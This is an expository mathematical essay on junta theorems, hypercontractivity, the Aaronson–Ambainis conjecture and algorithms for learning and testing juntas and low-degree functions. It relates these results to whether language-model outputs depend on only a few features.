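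The other view is that the network's own operations favour some coordinates. Its layers read activations through weighted sums, which don't change if we rotate the activations and apply the opposite rotation to the weights that read them. Such a recoding therefore needs no extra computation. But no weighted sum of two bits equals their parity (their sum modulo 2), so a network that stores the bits in separate directions needs a nonlinear step to compute it. On this view, an interaction of order 2 means that the network has not yet done that step. Once it has computed the parity and stored it in a separate direction, later layers can treat the parity as a main effect.

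This is a reason to allow only linear recodings, and what is known about language models so far is consistent with that restriction. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports no known case of a pretrained large language model representing a causal variable nonlinearly, though small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences do. The lack of known cases is weak evidence, since most methods look only for linear representations.

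The second view seems closer to the truth, but it does not determine a single set of coordinates. Even if we allow only linear recodings, we must still choose between a layer's original features and the eigenvectors that remove the pairwise interactions between them, and between a small dictionary and a large one. A claim that a model uses only low-order interactions is meaningful if the researchers fixed the dictionary before measuring the order and used the same one for every output. They can then check whether the order is lower in those features than in rotated coordinates.

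## When does low sensitivity mean that only a few variables matter?

Changing one row of a function's table can raise its degree from 2 to 20, so a theorem that depends on the exact degree is hard to apply to a measured function. Such a change barely affects total influence. In 1998 Ehud Friedgut proved that a function with low total influence is nearly a junta. If a function with on/off output has total influence I, then for every ε some function of at most 2^(O(I/ε)) variables agrees with it on all but a fraction ε of the inputs, where O(I/ε) means at most a constant times I/ε. The theorem is a partial converse of the fact that a k-junta has total influence at most k, which holds because each influence is at most 1.

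### The proof

Let f have output ±1, and let J be the set of variables with influence at least some threshold τ. The influences add up to I, so J has at most I/τ variables. Let k = 2I/ε, and let g be the sum of the terms of f that have order at most k and involve only variables in J. As in the first section, the weight of the terms left out of g limits how often the sign of g differs from f, so it is enough to show that this weight is at most ε.

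Some of the omitted terms have order above k, and the bound from the first section limits their weight to I/k, which is ε/2. The others have order at most k and contain at least one weak variable (influence below τ). Each weak variable contributes little, but there may be a million of them, and their influences could add up to nearly I. The proof therefore has to show that weak variables contribute even less at low order than their influences suggest.

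That reason is hypercontractivity, a property of averaging over noise. Take a function h and replace its value at each input x by its average over noisy copies of x, in which every variable flips independently with the same probability. As with noise stability, each term of order r shrinks by a power of ρ, here ρ^r, where ρ is 1 minus twice the flip probability. Write Th for the smoothed function. The Bonami–Beckner inequality, in the form used by Slote, Tseng and Volberg (2026), in *An $m^{2.943}$ Bohnenblust–Hille Bound on the Boolean Cube*, is

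E[(Th)²]^(1/2) ≤ E[|h|^p]^(1/p), for p between 1 and 2 and ρ at most √(p − 1).

Let p = 4/3 and ρ = 1/√3, which is a flip probability of about 21%. Suppose h takes only the values −1, 0 and 1 and is nonzero on a fraction δ of inputs. Its weight is δ before smoothing and at most δ^(3/2) afterwards, so if δ is 1/10,000, smoothing removes at least 99% of the weight. A function that is rarely nonzero must therefore have nearly all its weight at high order.

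For each variable i, let h be half the change in f when xᵢ goes from off to on. This h takes only the values −1, 0 and 1, and it is nonzero with probability equal to the influence of i. Its terms are the terms of f that contain xᵢ, with xᵢ struck out. The inequality, squared, becomes

Σ 3^(1−|S|) · f̂(S)² ≤ (influence of i)^(3/2), over the sets S that contain i.

For sets of size at most k, the factor 3^(1−|S|) is at least 3^(1−k), so the weight of those sets is at most 3^(k−1) times the influence to the power 3/2. For a weak variable this is at most 3^(k−1) · √τ times the influence, and summing over all weak variables gives at most 3^(k−1) · √τ · I. Choosing τ = 9^(1−k)/k² makes this bound equal to I/k, the remaining ε/2. The set J then has at most I · k² · 9^(k−1) variables.

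### How loose the bound is

The majority of three variables has total influence 1.5. For an error of 10%, k is 30 and the bound is about 6 × 10^30 variables, although the function depends on only three. A balanced function, one that is on for half of all inputs, always has total influence at least 1, so at 10% error the bound is never below 5 × 10^20. Getting it under a million requires k = 5, which means an error of 40%, when a constant guess has an error of 50%. With these constants, the theorem cannot exclude any features from any dictionary in use. Measuring the influences in a language model directly would be far more informative.

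*Towards a Proof of the Fourier–Entropy Conjecture?* (2019) notes that the junta theorem becomes trivial when the total influence is around 100 log n, because the number of variables it allows exceeds n. Better constants would not remove this difficulty. Very little is known about functions with total influence beyond that level.

The tribes function, which Michael Ben-Or and Nathan Linial introduced as a voting rule, shows that the exponential is unavoidable in general. It divides the variables into 2^w tribes of w variables each, and its output is on if at least one tribe is entirely on. Each tribe is entirely on with probability 2^(−w), so the output is off about 37% of the time. Flipping a variable changes the output only if the rest of its tribe is on and no other tribe is entirely on, which happens with probability about 0.74/2^w. The total influence is therefore about 0.74w, although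 the function has w · 2^w variables.

With w = 10 there are 1,024 tribes and 10,240 variables, and the total influence is about 7.4. A function of 512 variables can depend on at most 512 of the tribes. Whatever the values of those variables, at least one of the remaining tribes is entirely on with probability at least 39%, and the approximation error is at least 23%. The number of variables needed thus grows like 2^w, while the total influence grows like w. The ε in the exponent is also necessary. If a function equals tribes on a fraction 5ε of the inputs and is constant elsewhere, its total influence is smaller by roughly that factor, but approximating it with error ε still takes about as many variables as before.

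Friedgut's proof also produces an interaction list, the subsets of J with at most k members. It has at most 2^(O((I/ε)²)) terms. *Influence as soft sparsity* points out that this is far smaller than a full table over J, whose size is doubly exponential in I/ε. The Fourier entropy-influence conjecture, by Friedgut and Gil Kalai, would shorten the list further. For a ±1 output the squared coefficients sum to 1, so we can treat them as probabilities and compute their entropy, H. At most 2^(H/ε) terms carry all but ε of the weight. The conjecture is that H is at most a constant times I, which would reduce the list to 2^(O(I/ε)) terms. This was still open in November 2026, when *Fourier Entropy Bounds via Approximations* (2026) proved bounds on the entropy in terms of other measures of complexity.

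### Related theorems for on/off outputs

Several theorems have similar conclusions but different assumptions. In the table, f has on/off output, C is an absolute constant, and C_k is a constant that depends on k.

| Theorem | Assumption | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Kahn, Kalai and Linial (1988) | f has variance V | some variable has influence at least a constant times V · (log n)/n |
| Friedgut, Kalai and Naor (2002) | weight at most δ above order 1 | f differs from a constant, a single variable or its negation on at most Cδ of inputs |
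| Kindler and Safra (2002) | weight at most δ above order k | f differs from an on/off function of degree k on at most C_k · δ of inputs |
| Bourgain (2002) | weight above order k slightly smaller than 1/√k | f is close to a function of 2^(O(k)) variables |
| Diakonikolas and Servedio (2009) | f is a weighted vote with total influence I | f is within ε of a weighted vote of I² · poly(1/ε) variables |

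The influences add up to at least the variance V, so at least one of the n variables has influence at least V/n. Kahn, Kalai and Linial improved this bound by a factor of log n, to a constant times V(log n)/n. *On the Analysis of Boolean Functions and Fourier-Entropy-Influence Conjecture* (2023) proves it by contradiction, again using hypercontractivity. If every influence were below the bound, sets of up to about (log n)/10 variables would carry almost no weight. Nearly all the variance would then lie at higher order, so the total influence would be at least a constant times V log n, and the average influence would exceed the bound. The log n factor can't be improved by more than a constant, because the influences of the Tribes function are all equal and proportional to (log n)/n.

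The theorems on high-order weight are more useful for reading an interaction list. Friedgut, Kalai and Naor's theorem implies that if a balanced on/off output has an additive approximation with R² of 0.99, it must nearly coincide with a single feature or its negation. If a formula with main effects and pairwise interactions approximates an on/off output with R² extremely close to 1, Kindler and Safra's theorem gives a nearby on/off function of degree 2, which depends on at most four variables by Nisan and Szegedy's bound. A good second-order approximation is therefore a much stronger finding for a decision than for a score.

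Bourgain's theorem allows far more high-order weight, up to about 1/√k. The limit can't be much higher, because when n is large the majority of n bits has weight of about 0.51/√k above order k, yet a good approximation needs a constant share of its variables. Majority also illustrates the last row of the table. Its total influence is about 0.8√n, so Diakonikolas and Servedio's theorem allows a number of variables proportional to n, which is the right order, while Friedgut's allows a number exponential in √n. The improvement requires f to be a weighted vote, which is on when a weighted sum of its variables exceeds a threshold, and tribes with large groups is very far from any weighted vote.

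All these results assume that the input bits are independent fair coins. Friedgut's theorem fails when each feature is on in only about one in n inputs, as *Bounded Relative Boundary Implies Narrow DNF Approximation* (2026) shows with the OR of n bits.

Real features also have graded strengths. *An unified approach to the Junta theorem for discrete and continuous models* (2017) extends the junta theorem to some continuous variables, and *Small Influential Coalitions in $[0,1]^n$ via the Junta Theorem* (Friedgut, 2026) applies it to monotone on/off functions of variables between 0 and 1. Let L be the sum, over all variables, of the probability that moving that variable from 0 to 1 changes the output when the others are random. Then for every η, some set of at most e^(O(L/η)) variables can force one of the two outputs with probability at least 1 − η if we set them all to the same extreme. This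 is weaker than a junta, because the output may still depend on the other variables when the variables in the set take ordinary values.

### Real-valued outputs

For real outputs, low total influence does not imply a junta. For example, the sum of n ±1 bits divided by √n has variance 1 and total influence 1, but every main effect is 1/√n, so any k variables explain only k/n of the variance. With a million bits, any thousand explain 0.1%.

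Friedgut's proof fails at the step that uses hypercontractivity. Half the change from switching on a variable is now 1/√n on every input, whereas for a weak variable in a Boolean function it is ±1 on a few inputs and 0 on the rest. A constant has the same p-norm for every p, so the inequality gives no gain for weak variables.

This problem remains even if we require the output to be bounded. If we clip the rescaled average to the interval [−1, 1], its variance is still about 0.52 and its total influence is below 1, but the share of the variance explained by any fixed number of variables goes to zero as n grows.

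Vitaly Feldman and Jan Vondrák repaired the theorem in 2013 by counting absolute changes as well as squared ones. Let L be the sum, over all variables, of the average absolute value of half the change in output from flipping that variable. They showed that if the output lies between 0 and 1 and L is at most a constant, some function of 2^(O(1/ε²)) variables approximates the original function with a root mean squared error of ε. For a ±1 output, L equals the total influence, since half the change is always −1, 0 or 1. For the clipped average, L is about 0.68√n, which grows with n, so the repaired theorem does not cover that function.

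Their result fits into the proof above with one extra step. Hölder's inequality gives E[|h|^(4/3)]^(3/2) ≤ E|h| · √E[h²]. For a weak variable, √E[h²] is at most √τ, so the total low-order weight of the weak variables is at most 3^(k−1) · √τ · L. The rest of the proof is unchanged.

In 2007, Irit Dinur, Friedgut, Guy Kindler and Ryan O'Donnell showed that a function with values between −1 and 1 essentially depends on only 2^(O(k)) variables if its weight above order k is less than e^(−O(k² log k)). They also showed that this threshold is close to the best possible. It is far smaller than the threshold in Bourgain's theorem, which is about 1/√k. *Proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture* (Blanc, Docter and colleagues, 2026) states a consequence of the 2007 result, that a bounded function of exact degree d is close to a function of 2^(O(d))/ε² variables.

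We can get an explicit version from Feldman and Vondrák's idea. Filmus, Hatami, Keller and Lifshitz proved that L is at most d² for a function of degree d with values between −1 and 1. Substituting this bound into the proof gives an approximation with mean squared error δ that uses at most d⁵ · 9^(d−1)/δ² variables. If the dictionary has a million features and δ = 0.1, the limit at degree 2 is 28,800 variables, a small fraction of the dictionary. At degree 3 it is about two million, which is no restriction because it exceeds the size of the dictionary.

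Whether such a bound is useful for a logit depends on the logit's scale. To apply the bound, we must divide the logit by its largest possible absolute value, which may be far greater than its typical variation. For example, if a logit is the sum of a thousand equal and independent main effects, its variance after this rescaling is only 1/1,000. A constant then already achieves δ = 0.1, so the theorem gives no useful information.

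### The Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture

The bounds for bounded functions grow exponentially with the degree. Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis conjectured that the dependence is polynomial if we ask for only one important variable. They expect a function of degree d with values between 0 and 1 and variance v to have a variable whose influence is at least (v/d)^C, for some constant C. They were motivated by quantum computing, where the probability that an algorithm answers "yes" after reading its input T times is such a function, with degree at most 2T. If the conjecture holds, an ordinary algorithm could imitate the quantum one on most inputs by repeatedly reading an influential variable and fixing its value.

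The conjecture was already known to hold for on/off outputs. Low-degree on/off functions have shallow decision trees, and O'Donnell, Saks, Schramm and Servedio proved that any function with a shallow decision tree has an influential variable. For bounded outputs, the best general bound remained exponential in d. Slote and colleagues are among those who settled the case where all nonzero coefficients have the same size, using a Bohnenblust–Hille inequality, which limits the size of a bounded function's coefficients. Nathan Keller and Ohad Klein announced a full proof in 2019 but later withdrew it. Aaronson (2019), in *The Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture (2008-2019)*, had welcomed the proof before he had studied it carefully.

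On 6 November 2026 David Turturean, of the company Physical Superintelligence, posted a proof that an unreleased Anthropic model had found. *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (Turturean, 2026) shows that if a function's values lie between −1 and 1, some variable has influence at least c · v^(5/2)/d⁶, with c about 0.00008.

The argument starts by assigning a number to each variable at each input x, so that changing any set of variables changes the output by at most the sum of their numbers. For the average of n bits, 2/n for each variable is enough, which gives a total of 2. Avantika Agarwal and Shalev Ben-David had shown that, for a bounded function of degree d, such numbers always exist with a total of at most a constant times d². The rest of the proof does not use the degree.

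Next, we turn f into an on/off function that is on when f exceeds some level t. To flip this function, a change to x must move the value of f from f(x) past t, so if we divide the weights at x by |f(x) − t|, every change that flips it has total weight at least 1.

Turturean proves a new inequality for on/off functions with weights of this sort. Let A be the average of 1/(total weight) over all inputs, counting 0 wherever the output is off, and let B be the same with on and off exchanged. Some variable then has influence at least 4AB. If the output copies one variable, that variable has weight 1 and the others 0, so A and B are both 1/2 and 4AB equals the variable's influence, which is 1. His proof pairs up inputs using a determinant that cannot be zero.

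Inputs with values close to t have very high costs, but they barely affect A and B, which depend on the costs only through 1/cost. Blanc and colleagues point out that a version using the highest cost would fail here. For t near the mean, A and B are each at least a constant times v/d². Averaging over levels then gives an influential variable for f from the one for the on/off functions.

There is good reason to accept the proof. Turturean reports that the main theorem was verified in Lean, a program that checks each logical step of a proof. Blanc and colleagues gave a shorter version of the argument with weaker exponents. *A short proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture via the completion framework* (Huffstutler, Miloschewsky and Podder, 2026) gives a second proof, which uses only a special case of Turturean's inequality and includes its own proof of that case. Root.cz's *Důkaz významné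 matematické domněnky o kvantových počítačích nalezen s pomocí AI* notes that the work had not yet been peer reviewed. According to UA.News' *AI at PSI helped solve an 18-year quantum computing problem*, Aaronson wrote that he did not fully understand the proof but considered it correct.

The best possible exponents are unknown. The average of n bits has degree 1 and variance 1/n, and each bit has influence 1/n², so the exponent on v must be at least 2. The majority of n bits has variance 1, and each bit has influence at most 1/√n, so the bound must also depend on the degree.

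The new theorem is no improvement at the low orders that a person could read. The guaranteed influences below are for a function with values between −1 and 1 and variance 1/4, and the older bound is the version that Defant, Mastyło and Pérez proved.

| Degree | Older exponential bound | Turturean's bound |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.3 × 10^(−6) | 3.9 × 10^(−8) |
| 3 | 4.7 × 10^(−9) | 3.4 × 10^(−9) |
| 10 | 2.7 × 10^(−23) | 2.5 × 10^(−12) |

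With a million features, some variable must have influence of at least 2.5 × 10^(−7), because the influences add up to at least the variance. Only the older bound at degree 2 improves on that. But the new theorem holds up better than Friedgut's when features are not fair coins. *Distributional Variants of the Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture* (2026) shows that the conjecture for fair coins implies the same statement for variables that are on with any fixed probability p, with a loss polynomial in p.

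Knowing that one variable is influential is also much weaker than having a short list of the relevant variables. After we read that variable, the next influential variable may depend on the value we saw. Repeating this gives a decision tree that reads a limited number of variables on most inputs but may contain a great many in total. For the address function, the tree would read the m address bits, which have influence 1/2 each, and then the one data bit they select. It reads only m + 1 variables on any input, but the function depends on all 2^m data bits, and no much smaller set of variables approximates it well.

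## Can the few relevant variables be found from examples or queries?

A function may depend on only ten of a million features, but a learner still has to find which ten. In the junta learning problem, which Avrim Blum posed in 1994, an unknown function with on/off output depends on at most k of n variables. The learner must find those variables and the output for each of their 2^k settings. In the standard version, the learner sees only random examples, each consisting of an input whose variables are set by fair coin flips and the function's output for that input.

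Counting gives a lower limit on the number of examples. There are about n^k/k! sets of k variables and 2^(2^k) possible tables for each set, and each example supplies one bit of output. With a million variables and k = 10, the learner therefore needs at least about 1,200 examples. On the order of k log n + 2^k examples are also enough, according to *Multiple Random Oracles Are Better Than One* (2008).

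The difficulty is computation. The obvious method checks every set of ten variables for two examples that agree on all ten but have different outputs, which rules that set out. There are about 3 × 10^53 sets to check.

### Main effects reveal most juntas

Every variable in a Fourier term with a nonzero coefficient is relevant. Such terms are easiest to look for at order 1, where there are only a million coefficients, one per variable, and the same examples can be used to estimate all of them.

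Estimating each variable's main effect from examples usually reveals the relevant variables. Mossel, O'Donnell and Servedio (2003) point out in *Learning Juntas* that when k is large, nearly every function of k variables has a nonzero main effect for each variable. A main effect is zero only if the variable agrees with the output on exactly half of the truth table's rows. In a random table on ten variables, each variable has about a 2.5% chance of this, and all ten main effects are zero in fewer than one table in a trillion. A typical main effect is about 0.03, so 100,000 examples are enough to make most of them stand out among a million estimates.

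A learner needs to detect only one relevant variable to start. It can then split the examples by that variable's value and search each part separately for others, stopping when the output is constant in every part.

This search fails on parity because parity has no main effects, but Gaussian elimination finds a pure parity quickly. With 0/1 bits, the output is the sum modulo 2 of an unknown subset of the n variables, so each example gives a linear equation in n unknowns. Slightly more than n examples usually determine the solution. The hard cases combine a parity with something nonlinear.

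### Functions with no low-order terms

Suppose there are a million variables, and the output is the XOR of eight of them with the AND of two others. Every Fourier term contains all eight XOR variables, so a search by order would have to reach the roughly 2.5 × 10^43 sets of eight. But if we write the function as a sum modulo 2 of ANDs, no AND has more than two variables. We can then find the coefficients of the single variables and pairs by solving a system of linear equations. The system has about 5 × 10^11 unknowns, which is still enormous but far smaller than the search by order.

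Mossel and colleagues showed that a similar trade-off holds for every junta. Suppose a ±1 function of k variables has no terms of order below t, not even a constant, and is not the parity of all k variables or its negation. Multiplying it by that parity moves each term to the complementary set, so the product has degree at most k − t. The product's F₂-degree (the size of the largest AND when it is written as a sum of ANDs modulo 2) is also at most k − t. In 0/1 coding, multiplying by the parity adds single variables modulo 2, which creates no larger ANDs, so the original function has F₂-degree at most k − t too.

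The argument does not cover functions with a nonzero constant term but no other low-order terms. Mossel and colleagues proved that these functions have a nonconstant term of order at most 2k/3.

Their algorithm therefore tries both methods. Checking all sets of up to t variables takes about n^t steps. Solving for ANDs of up to k − t variables takes about n^(ω(k−t)) steps, where ω is the exponent of matrix multiplication. Multiplying two N × N matrices takes about N^ω steps, and ω is below 2.38. The two step counts are equal when t is about 0.704k, which gives a total of about n^(0.7k).

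Gregory Valiant's 2012 paper *Finding Correlations in Subquadratic Time, with Applications to Learning Parities and Juntas* gave a faster way to search for Fourier terms. To find a set of r variables, we can form the product of every set of r/2 variables and look for two products that match unusually often among examples with the same output. Comparing every pair of products would save no time, so Valiant adds the products together in random groups. A matching pair leaves a slight correlation between the totals of its two groups, and fast matrix multiplication compares all the groups at once.

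His best version finds a set of r variables in about n^(ωr/3) steps. With t = 3k/4, both halves of the junta algorithm take about n^(ωk/4) steps, which is less than n^(0.6k). This is still the fastest known method, according to *New Statistical and Computational Results for Learning Junta Distributions* (Beretta, 2025). For a million variables and k = 10, it takes about 10^36 steps, or about 30 billion years on a computer that performs 10^18 steps per second.

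### Noisy parity

Gaussian elimination solves the equations exactly, so it gives a useless answer when some outputs are wrong, for example when 1% of a million equations are false. Valiant notes that the number of examples needed to identify the parity stays proportional to n for any fixed noise rate below one half, but the computation becomes much harder. The best known method for a noisy parity of k variables takes about n^(0.8k) steps, or 10^48 in our example.

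Noisy parity is at least as hard as junta learning. Vitaly Feldman and colleagues showed how to use any algorithm for noisy parity to learn juntas, with or without noise. Beretta explains that adding carefully chosen noise can cancel every term of the junta except the constant and one other, leaving something that looks like a noisy parity.

Nobody has proved that every algorithm must be slow, though some cryptographic schemes rely on noisy parity being hard. Algorithms that use examples only through averages are provably slow, because different parities are uncorrelated and any one average can rule out only a few of them. Mossel and colleagues state that q averages, each with error τ, can succeed only if q/τ² is at least the number of sets of k variables. With an error of 0.001, our example requires about 3 × 10^47 averages. Beretta notes that the same n^k barrier applies to neural networks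 trained by gradient descent.

The noisy version is the relevant one for neural networks because, even if a network's output is repeatable, any effect outside the parity acts as noise for someone trying to find the parity.

### When random examples are enough

In a monotone function with k relevant variables, every relevant variable has a main effect of at least 2/2^k, so the main effects identify all of them. For k = 10 this minimum is about 0.002, and detecting it among a million variables takes roughly 30 million examples. *Learning symmetric k-juntas in time n^o(k)*, by Kolountzakis, Markakis and Mehta, gives a faster method for symmetric juntas, whose output depends only on how many of the relevant variables are on. With n variables in total, it takes n^(O(k/log k)) steps.

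Biased inputs also make the relevant variables easier to find. Mossel and colleagues show that if the variables are independent and each has its own probability of being on, then for almost every choice of these probabilities, every relevant variable of every k-junta correlates with the output. Fair coins are an exception, because the parity of two or more fair bits is uncorrelated with each bit.

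The correlations can still be too small to measure. If each ±1 variable has mean μ, one variable's covariance with a parity of k variables that includes it is μ^(k−1)(1 − μ²). For a parity of ten variables that are each on 75% of the time, this is about 0.0015, which is detectable with tens of millions of examples. If they are on 55% of the time, it is about 10^(−9), and detecting it takes more than 10^18 examples.

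When inputs are correlated, an irrelevant variable can correlate with the output because it is correlated with a relevant one. Chandrasekaran and Klivans (2025), in *Learning Juntas under Markov Random Fields*, handle distributions in which each variable depends directly on only a few others, its neighbours. They group the examples by the values of a variable's neighbours and measure its correlation with the output inside each group. Irrelevant variables then have no correlation with the output, and small random changes to the variables' individual biases make it very likely that each relevant variable has some.

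Their algorithm runs in polynomial time if k and the number of neighbours are at most proportional to log n. But the groups shrink quickly as the number of neighbours grows. With 20 neighbours that are each on about half the time, a group contains about one example in a million. It is unclear whether the features of a language model have so few neighbours.

### Choosing the inputs

Junta learning becomes easy if the learner can make queries, meaning that it chooses an input and sees the output. Blum and Pat Langley observed that any two inputs with different outputs can be used to find a relevant variable. We take two such inputs and build a third that agrees with one of them on half of the variables where they differ, and with the other on the rest. Its output must differ from that of one of the original inputs. We keep that pair, which has half as many differences, and repeat. With a million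 variables, the two inputs differ in a single variable after at most 20 steps, and that variable is relevant.

To find the next variable, we hold the known ones fixed, redraw the others until the output changes, and search again. Ten searches take at most 200 queries, and querying every setting of the ten variables to fill in the table takes another 1,024. Finding pairs of inputs with different outputs usually adds few queries. Parity is one of the easiest cases, since two random inputs give different outputs half the time, but an AND of ten variables is on for only one random input in 1,024. The total is on the order of a thousand queries, compared with about 10^36 steps from random examples.

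Researchers who have a model's weights can make such queries by switching features on or off inside the network and running it again. Users of a closed model can edit its input text. The hardness of learning from random examples therefore doesn't prevent them from finding interactions in a network. But switching on a random half of one million features produces activations unlike any that text produces, so the outputs may reveal little about the model's ordinary behaviour. If researchers use only activations recorded on real text, they are again learning from examples, and the inputs are correlated.

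### Testing for a junta

Sometimes we only want to know whether a short list of relevant variables exists. A junta tester queries the function and must accept every k-junta with probability at least 2/3. It must also reject, with at least the same probability, every function that differs from each k-junta on at least a fraction ε of inputs. It may give either answer for functions in between.

The number of queries need not depend on n, because we can randomly assign the variables to blocks, with the number of blocks depending only on k and ε, and run the binary search over blocks instead of variables. If more than k blocks affect the output, the function is not a k-junta.

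Bao, Liu and colleagues summarise the progress in *Efficient Non-Adaptive Quantum Algorithms for Tolerant Junta Testing* (2025). Eldar Fischer and colleagues gave the first general tester in 2004, with about k² queries. Eric Blais reduced this to order k log k in 2009, and Mert Sağlam proved in 2018 that no tester can improve on that by more than a constant factor. Including the dependence on ε, Blais's bound is k log k + k/ε. For k = 10 and ε = 1%, that is about a thousand queries, up to a constant factor, regardless of the number of features.

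No real model is exactly a junta, though. Most language models rescale each activation vector by its overall size before a layer processes it, so every active feature has at least a slight effect on the logits. Even a decision between two words can depend on a minor feature when the scores are close. An exact tester is allowed to reject a function even if ten features determine its output on 99.9% of inputs. Nadimpalli and Patel (2024) raise the same objection to exact testing in *Optimal Non-Adaptive Tolerant Junta Testing via Local Estimators*.

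A tolerant tester must accept any function within distance ε₁ of some k-junta and reject any function at distance at least ε₂ from every k-junta. The distance between two functions is the fraction of inputs on which they differ.

If someone has already proposed a set of features, it is easy to check with queries. We hold those features fixed, draw the others at random twice, and see whether the output changes. If the less common output has probability p for a given setting of the proposed features, the two draws disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), which lies between p and 2p. So if the output changes in 4% of trials, the best function of the proposed features is wrong on between 2% and 4% of inputs. A few thousand queries are enough to estimate the rate of change well, however many features there are.

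Deciding whether any set of k features would be enough is much harder, because there are so many sets to consider. Nadimpalli and Patel reuse the same queries for all of them. In the simplest case, with n = 2k, they query a random input and every input within about √k flips of it. From these outputs they estimate, for each candidate set, the average output when the variables in that set are fixed. A much smaller neighbourhood would not work. For example, the majority of k bits has an average of zero over all inputs, but it is usually constant within a small fraction of √k flips of a random input.

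The table gives the number of queries for fixed ε, ε₁ and ε₂, leaving out logarithmic factors, including those in the exponents.

| Question | All queries chosen in advance | Later queries depend on earlier answers |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly a k-junta, or far from all? | k^(3/2) | k |
| Close to a k-junta, or far from all? | 2^(√k) | at most 2^(k^(1/3)) |

All the entries are known to be optimal except the last, which comes from *A Mysterious Connection Between Tolerant Junta Testing and Agnostically Learning Conjunctions* (Chen, Patel and Servedio, 2025). The best known lower bound for that case is k^(Ω(log(1/(ε₂−ε₁)))), where Ω(·) means at least a constant times the quantity in brackets. This bound exceeds every fixed power of k only if the gap between ε₁ and ε₂ shrinks as k grows. Tal and Yuan (2026), in *Quantum Advantage in Tolerant Junta Testing*, point out that even for ε₁ = 0.01 and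 ε₂ = 0.49, nobody has shown that the number of queries must grow faster than a polynomial in k.

The exponential growth in queries hardly matters for k = 10 features, since an earlier method uses 2^k queries times a polynomial in k, and 2^10 is about a thousand. It matters for hundreds of features. The bounds count only queries, and Nadimpalli and Patel's algorithm still needs computing time exponential in k.

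## Can the large interactions be found without testing every subset?

A function can have a short interaction list without being a junta. For example, a list of 500 pairs that share no features has only 500 entries but involves 1,000 features. To find such a list, we need to search for large Fourier coefficients instead of relevant variables. Below, the output is a number between −1 and 1 (including on/off outputs coded as ±1), the inputs are independent fair coin flips, and logarithms are natural unless written log₂.

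### Estimating every small subset

A Fourier coefficient is an average, so we can estimate it from random examples. Nathan Linial, Yishay Mansour and Noam Nisan used this in their 1993 low-degree algorithm for learning shallow circuits, whose Fourier weight lies mostly on small subsets. The algorithm takes N random examples and estimates the coefficient of every subset S of at most d variables by averaging the output times x^S over them. It then multiplies each estimate by x^S and adds up the results to approximate the function. *Low-Degree Learning from Localization Schemes* (2026) describes this as projecting the function onto the low-degree polynomials.

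By Parseval's identity, the mean squared error is the weight above order d, which more examples cannot reduce, plus the sum of the squared errors of the estimates. Each estimate is an average of N numbers between −1 and 1, so its expected squared error is at most 1/N, and the expected sum is at most the number of subsets divided by N. With 1,000 features and d = 2 there are about 500,000 subsets, so 5 million examples bring this bound down to 0.1. With a million features, we need 5 trillion examples.

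A guarantee usually also includes a probability of failure, δ, because a learner can be unlucky and see unrepresentative examples (Servedio, 2025, *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory*). *Learning Low-Degree Functions from a Logarithmic Number of Random Queries* (Eskenazis and Ivanisvili, 2021) gives the number of examples for error ε as (2n^d/ε) · log(2n^d/δ).

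Most of these examples are wasted. If only 500 of the 500,000 pairs have nonzero coefficients, the algorithm still adds 499,500 terms that consist entirely of estimation error.

### Why log n examples can be enough

The natural remedy is to drop the small estimates. According to *Three lectures on Fourier analysis and learning theory* (2024), Eskenazis and Ivanisvili changed little else in the algorithm, but this reduced the number of examples needed from n^d log n to log n for any fixed degree and error. (Another group had reached n^(d−1) log n earlier in 2021.) Eskenazis and Ivanisvili's method has three steps.

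1. Choose an accuracy b and take enough examples to estimate every coefficient up to order d to within b. A single estimate misses by more than b with probability at most 2 · exp(−Nb²/2). To cover M subsets at once, it is enough to take N = (2/b²) · log(2M/δ). Since M is at most about n^d, N grows only like d log n.
2. Keep the terms whose estimates are at least b(1 + √(d+1)) in absolute value.
3. Use the sum of the kept terms as the approximation.

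The hard part is showing that the dropped terms do not matter. Parseval's identity limits the sum of the squared coefficients to 1, but a million coefficients of 0.001 reach that limit, and the method would drop them all. We need to show why a bounded function of low degree cannot have coefficients like these.

For degree 1, this follows from setting each variable to match the sign of its coefficient. Every term is then positive, so the output equals the sum of the absolute coefficients (up to the constant). Since the output is at most 1, so is that sum. If there are a million equal main effects, each is at most one millionth, and their squares add up to at most one millionth.

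For higher degrees, we usually cannot make every term positive at once, but some input still makes enough of them agree. This is the content of the Bohnenblust–Hille inequality, which dates from 1931 and originally concerned infinite series in number theory. In its Boolean form, a function of degree d with values between −1 and 1 satisfies

Σ |f̂(S)|^p ≤ B^p, with p = 2d/(d + 1),

where B depends on d but not on the number of variables. The exponent p is 1 for degree 1, 4/3 for degree 2 and 3/2 for degree 3. Because it is below 2, small coefficients count for more in this sum than in the sum of squares. At most (B/t)^p coefficients can be as large as t, and all the coefficients smaller than t have a combined weight of at most t^(2−p) · B^p. Neither limit depends on n, so we can choose b without knowing n.

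Suppose the million coefficients of 0.001 described earlier belong to pairs. For degree 2, B must be at least √2, according to *Bohnenblust–Hille constant on the Boolean cube*, a reference page that credits the bound to the address function. With B = √2, the inequality shows that this function must reach an absolute value of at least 22 on some input, so it is far from bounded by 1. With the same B, the error formula of Eskenazis and Ivanisvili gives about 3.5 million examples for 1,000 features, an error of 0.1 and 99% confidence, which is about as many as the low-degree algorithm needs. With a million features, the formula gives 6 million examples, while the low-degree algorithm needs 5 trillion.

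No method can succeed with many fewer than log n examples, where n is the number of variables. Ten random examples give each variable a sequence of ten on/off values, and only 1,024 such sequences are possible. With a million variables, about a thousand share each sequence. If the output copies one of those thousand, the learner cannot tell which.

The theorem requires every coefficient above degree d to be exactly zero. The majority of about a million bits has 64% of its weight on main effects, but each main effect has a coefficient of only 0.0008. The low-degree algorithm with d = 1 would recover these coefficients from about ten million examples, while the thresholded version, with a threshold chosen independently of n, would drop them all. Majority is bounded by 1, but its degree-1 part reaches about 800 when all the bits are on. A neural network's function is at best nearly of low degree,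 so thresholding could drop much of its weight in the same way. Rescaling a logit to lie between −1 and 1 also shrinks all of its coefficients.

### Why the running time still grows as n^d

The thresholded method needs few examples but still computes an average for every subset of up to d variables. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) likewise identifies the number of coefficients to estimate as the bottleneck in low-degree learning. The table shows what the method requires for a million features, with 99% confidence that every estimate is within 0.05 of its true value, on a computer that performs 10^18 steps per second.

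| Highest order | Subsets | Examples | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 × 10^11 | 26,000 | 0.01 seconds |
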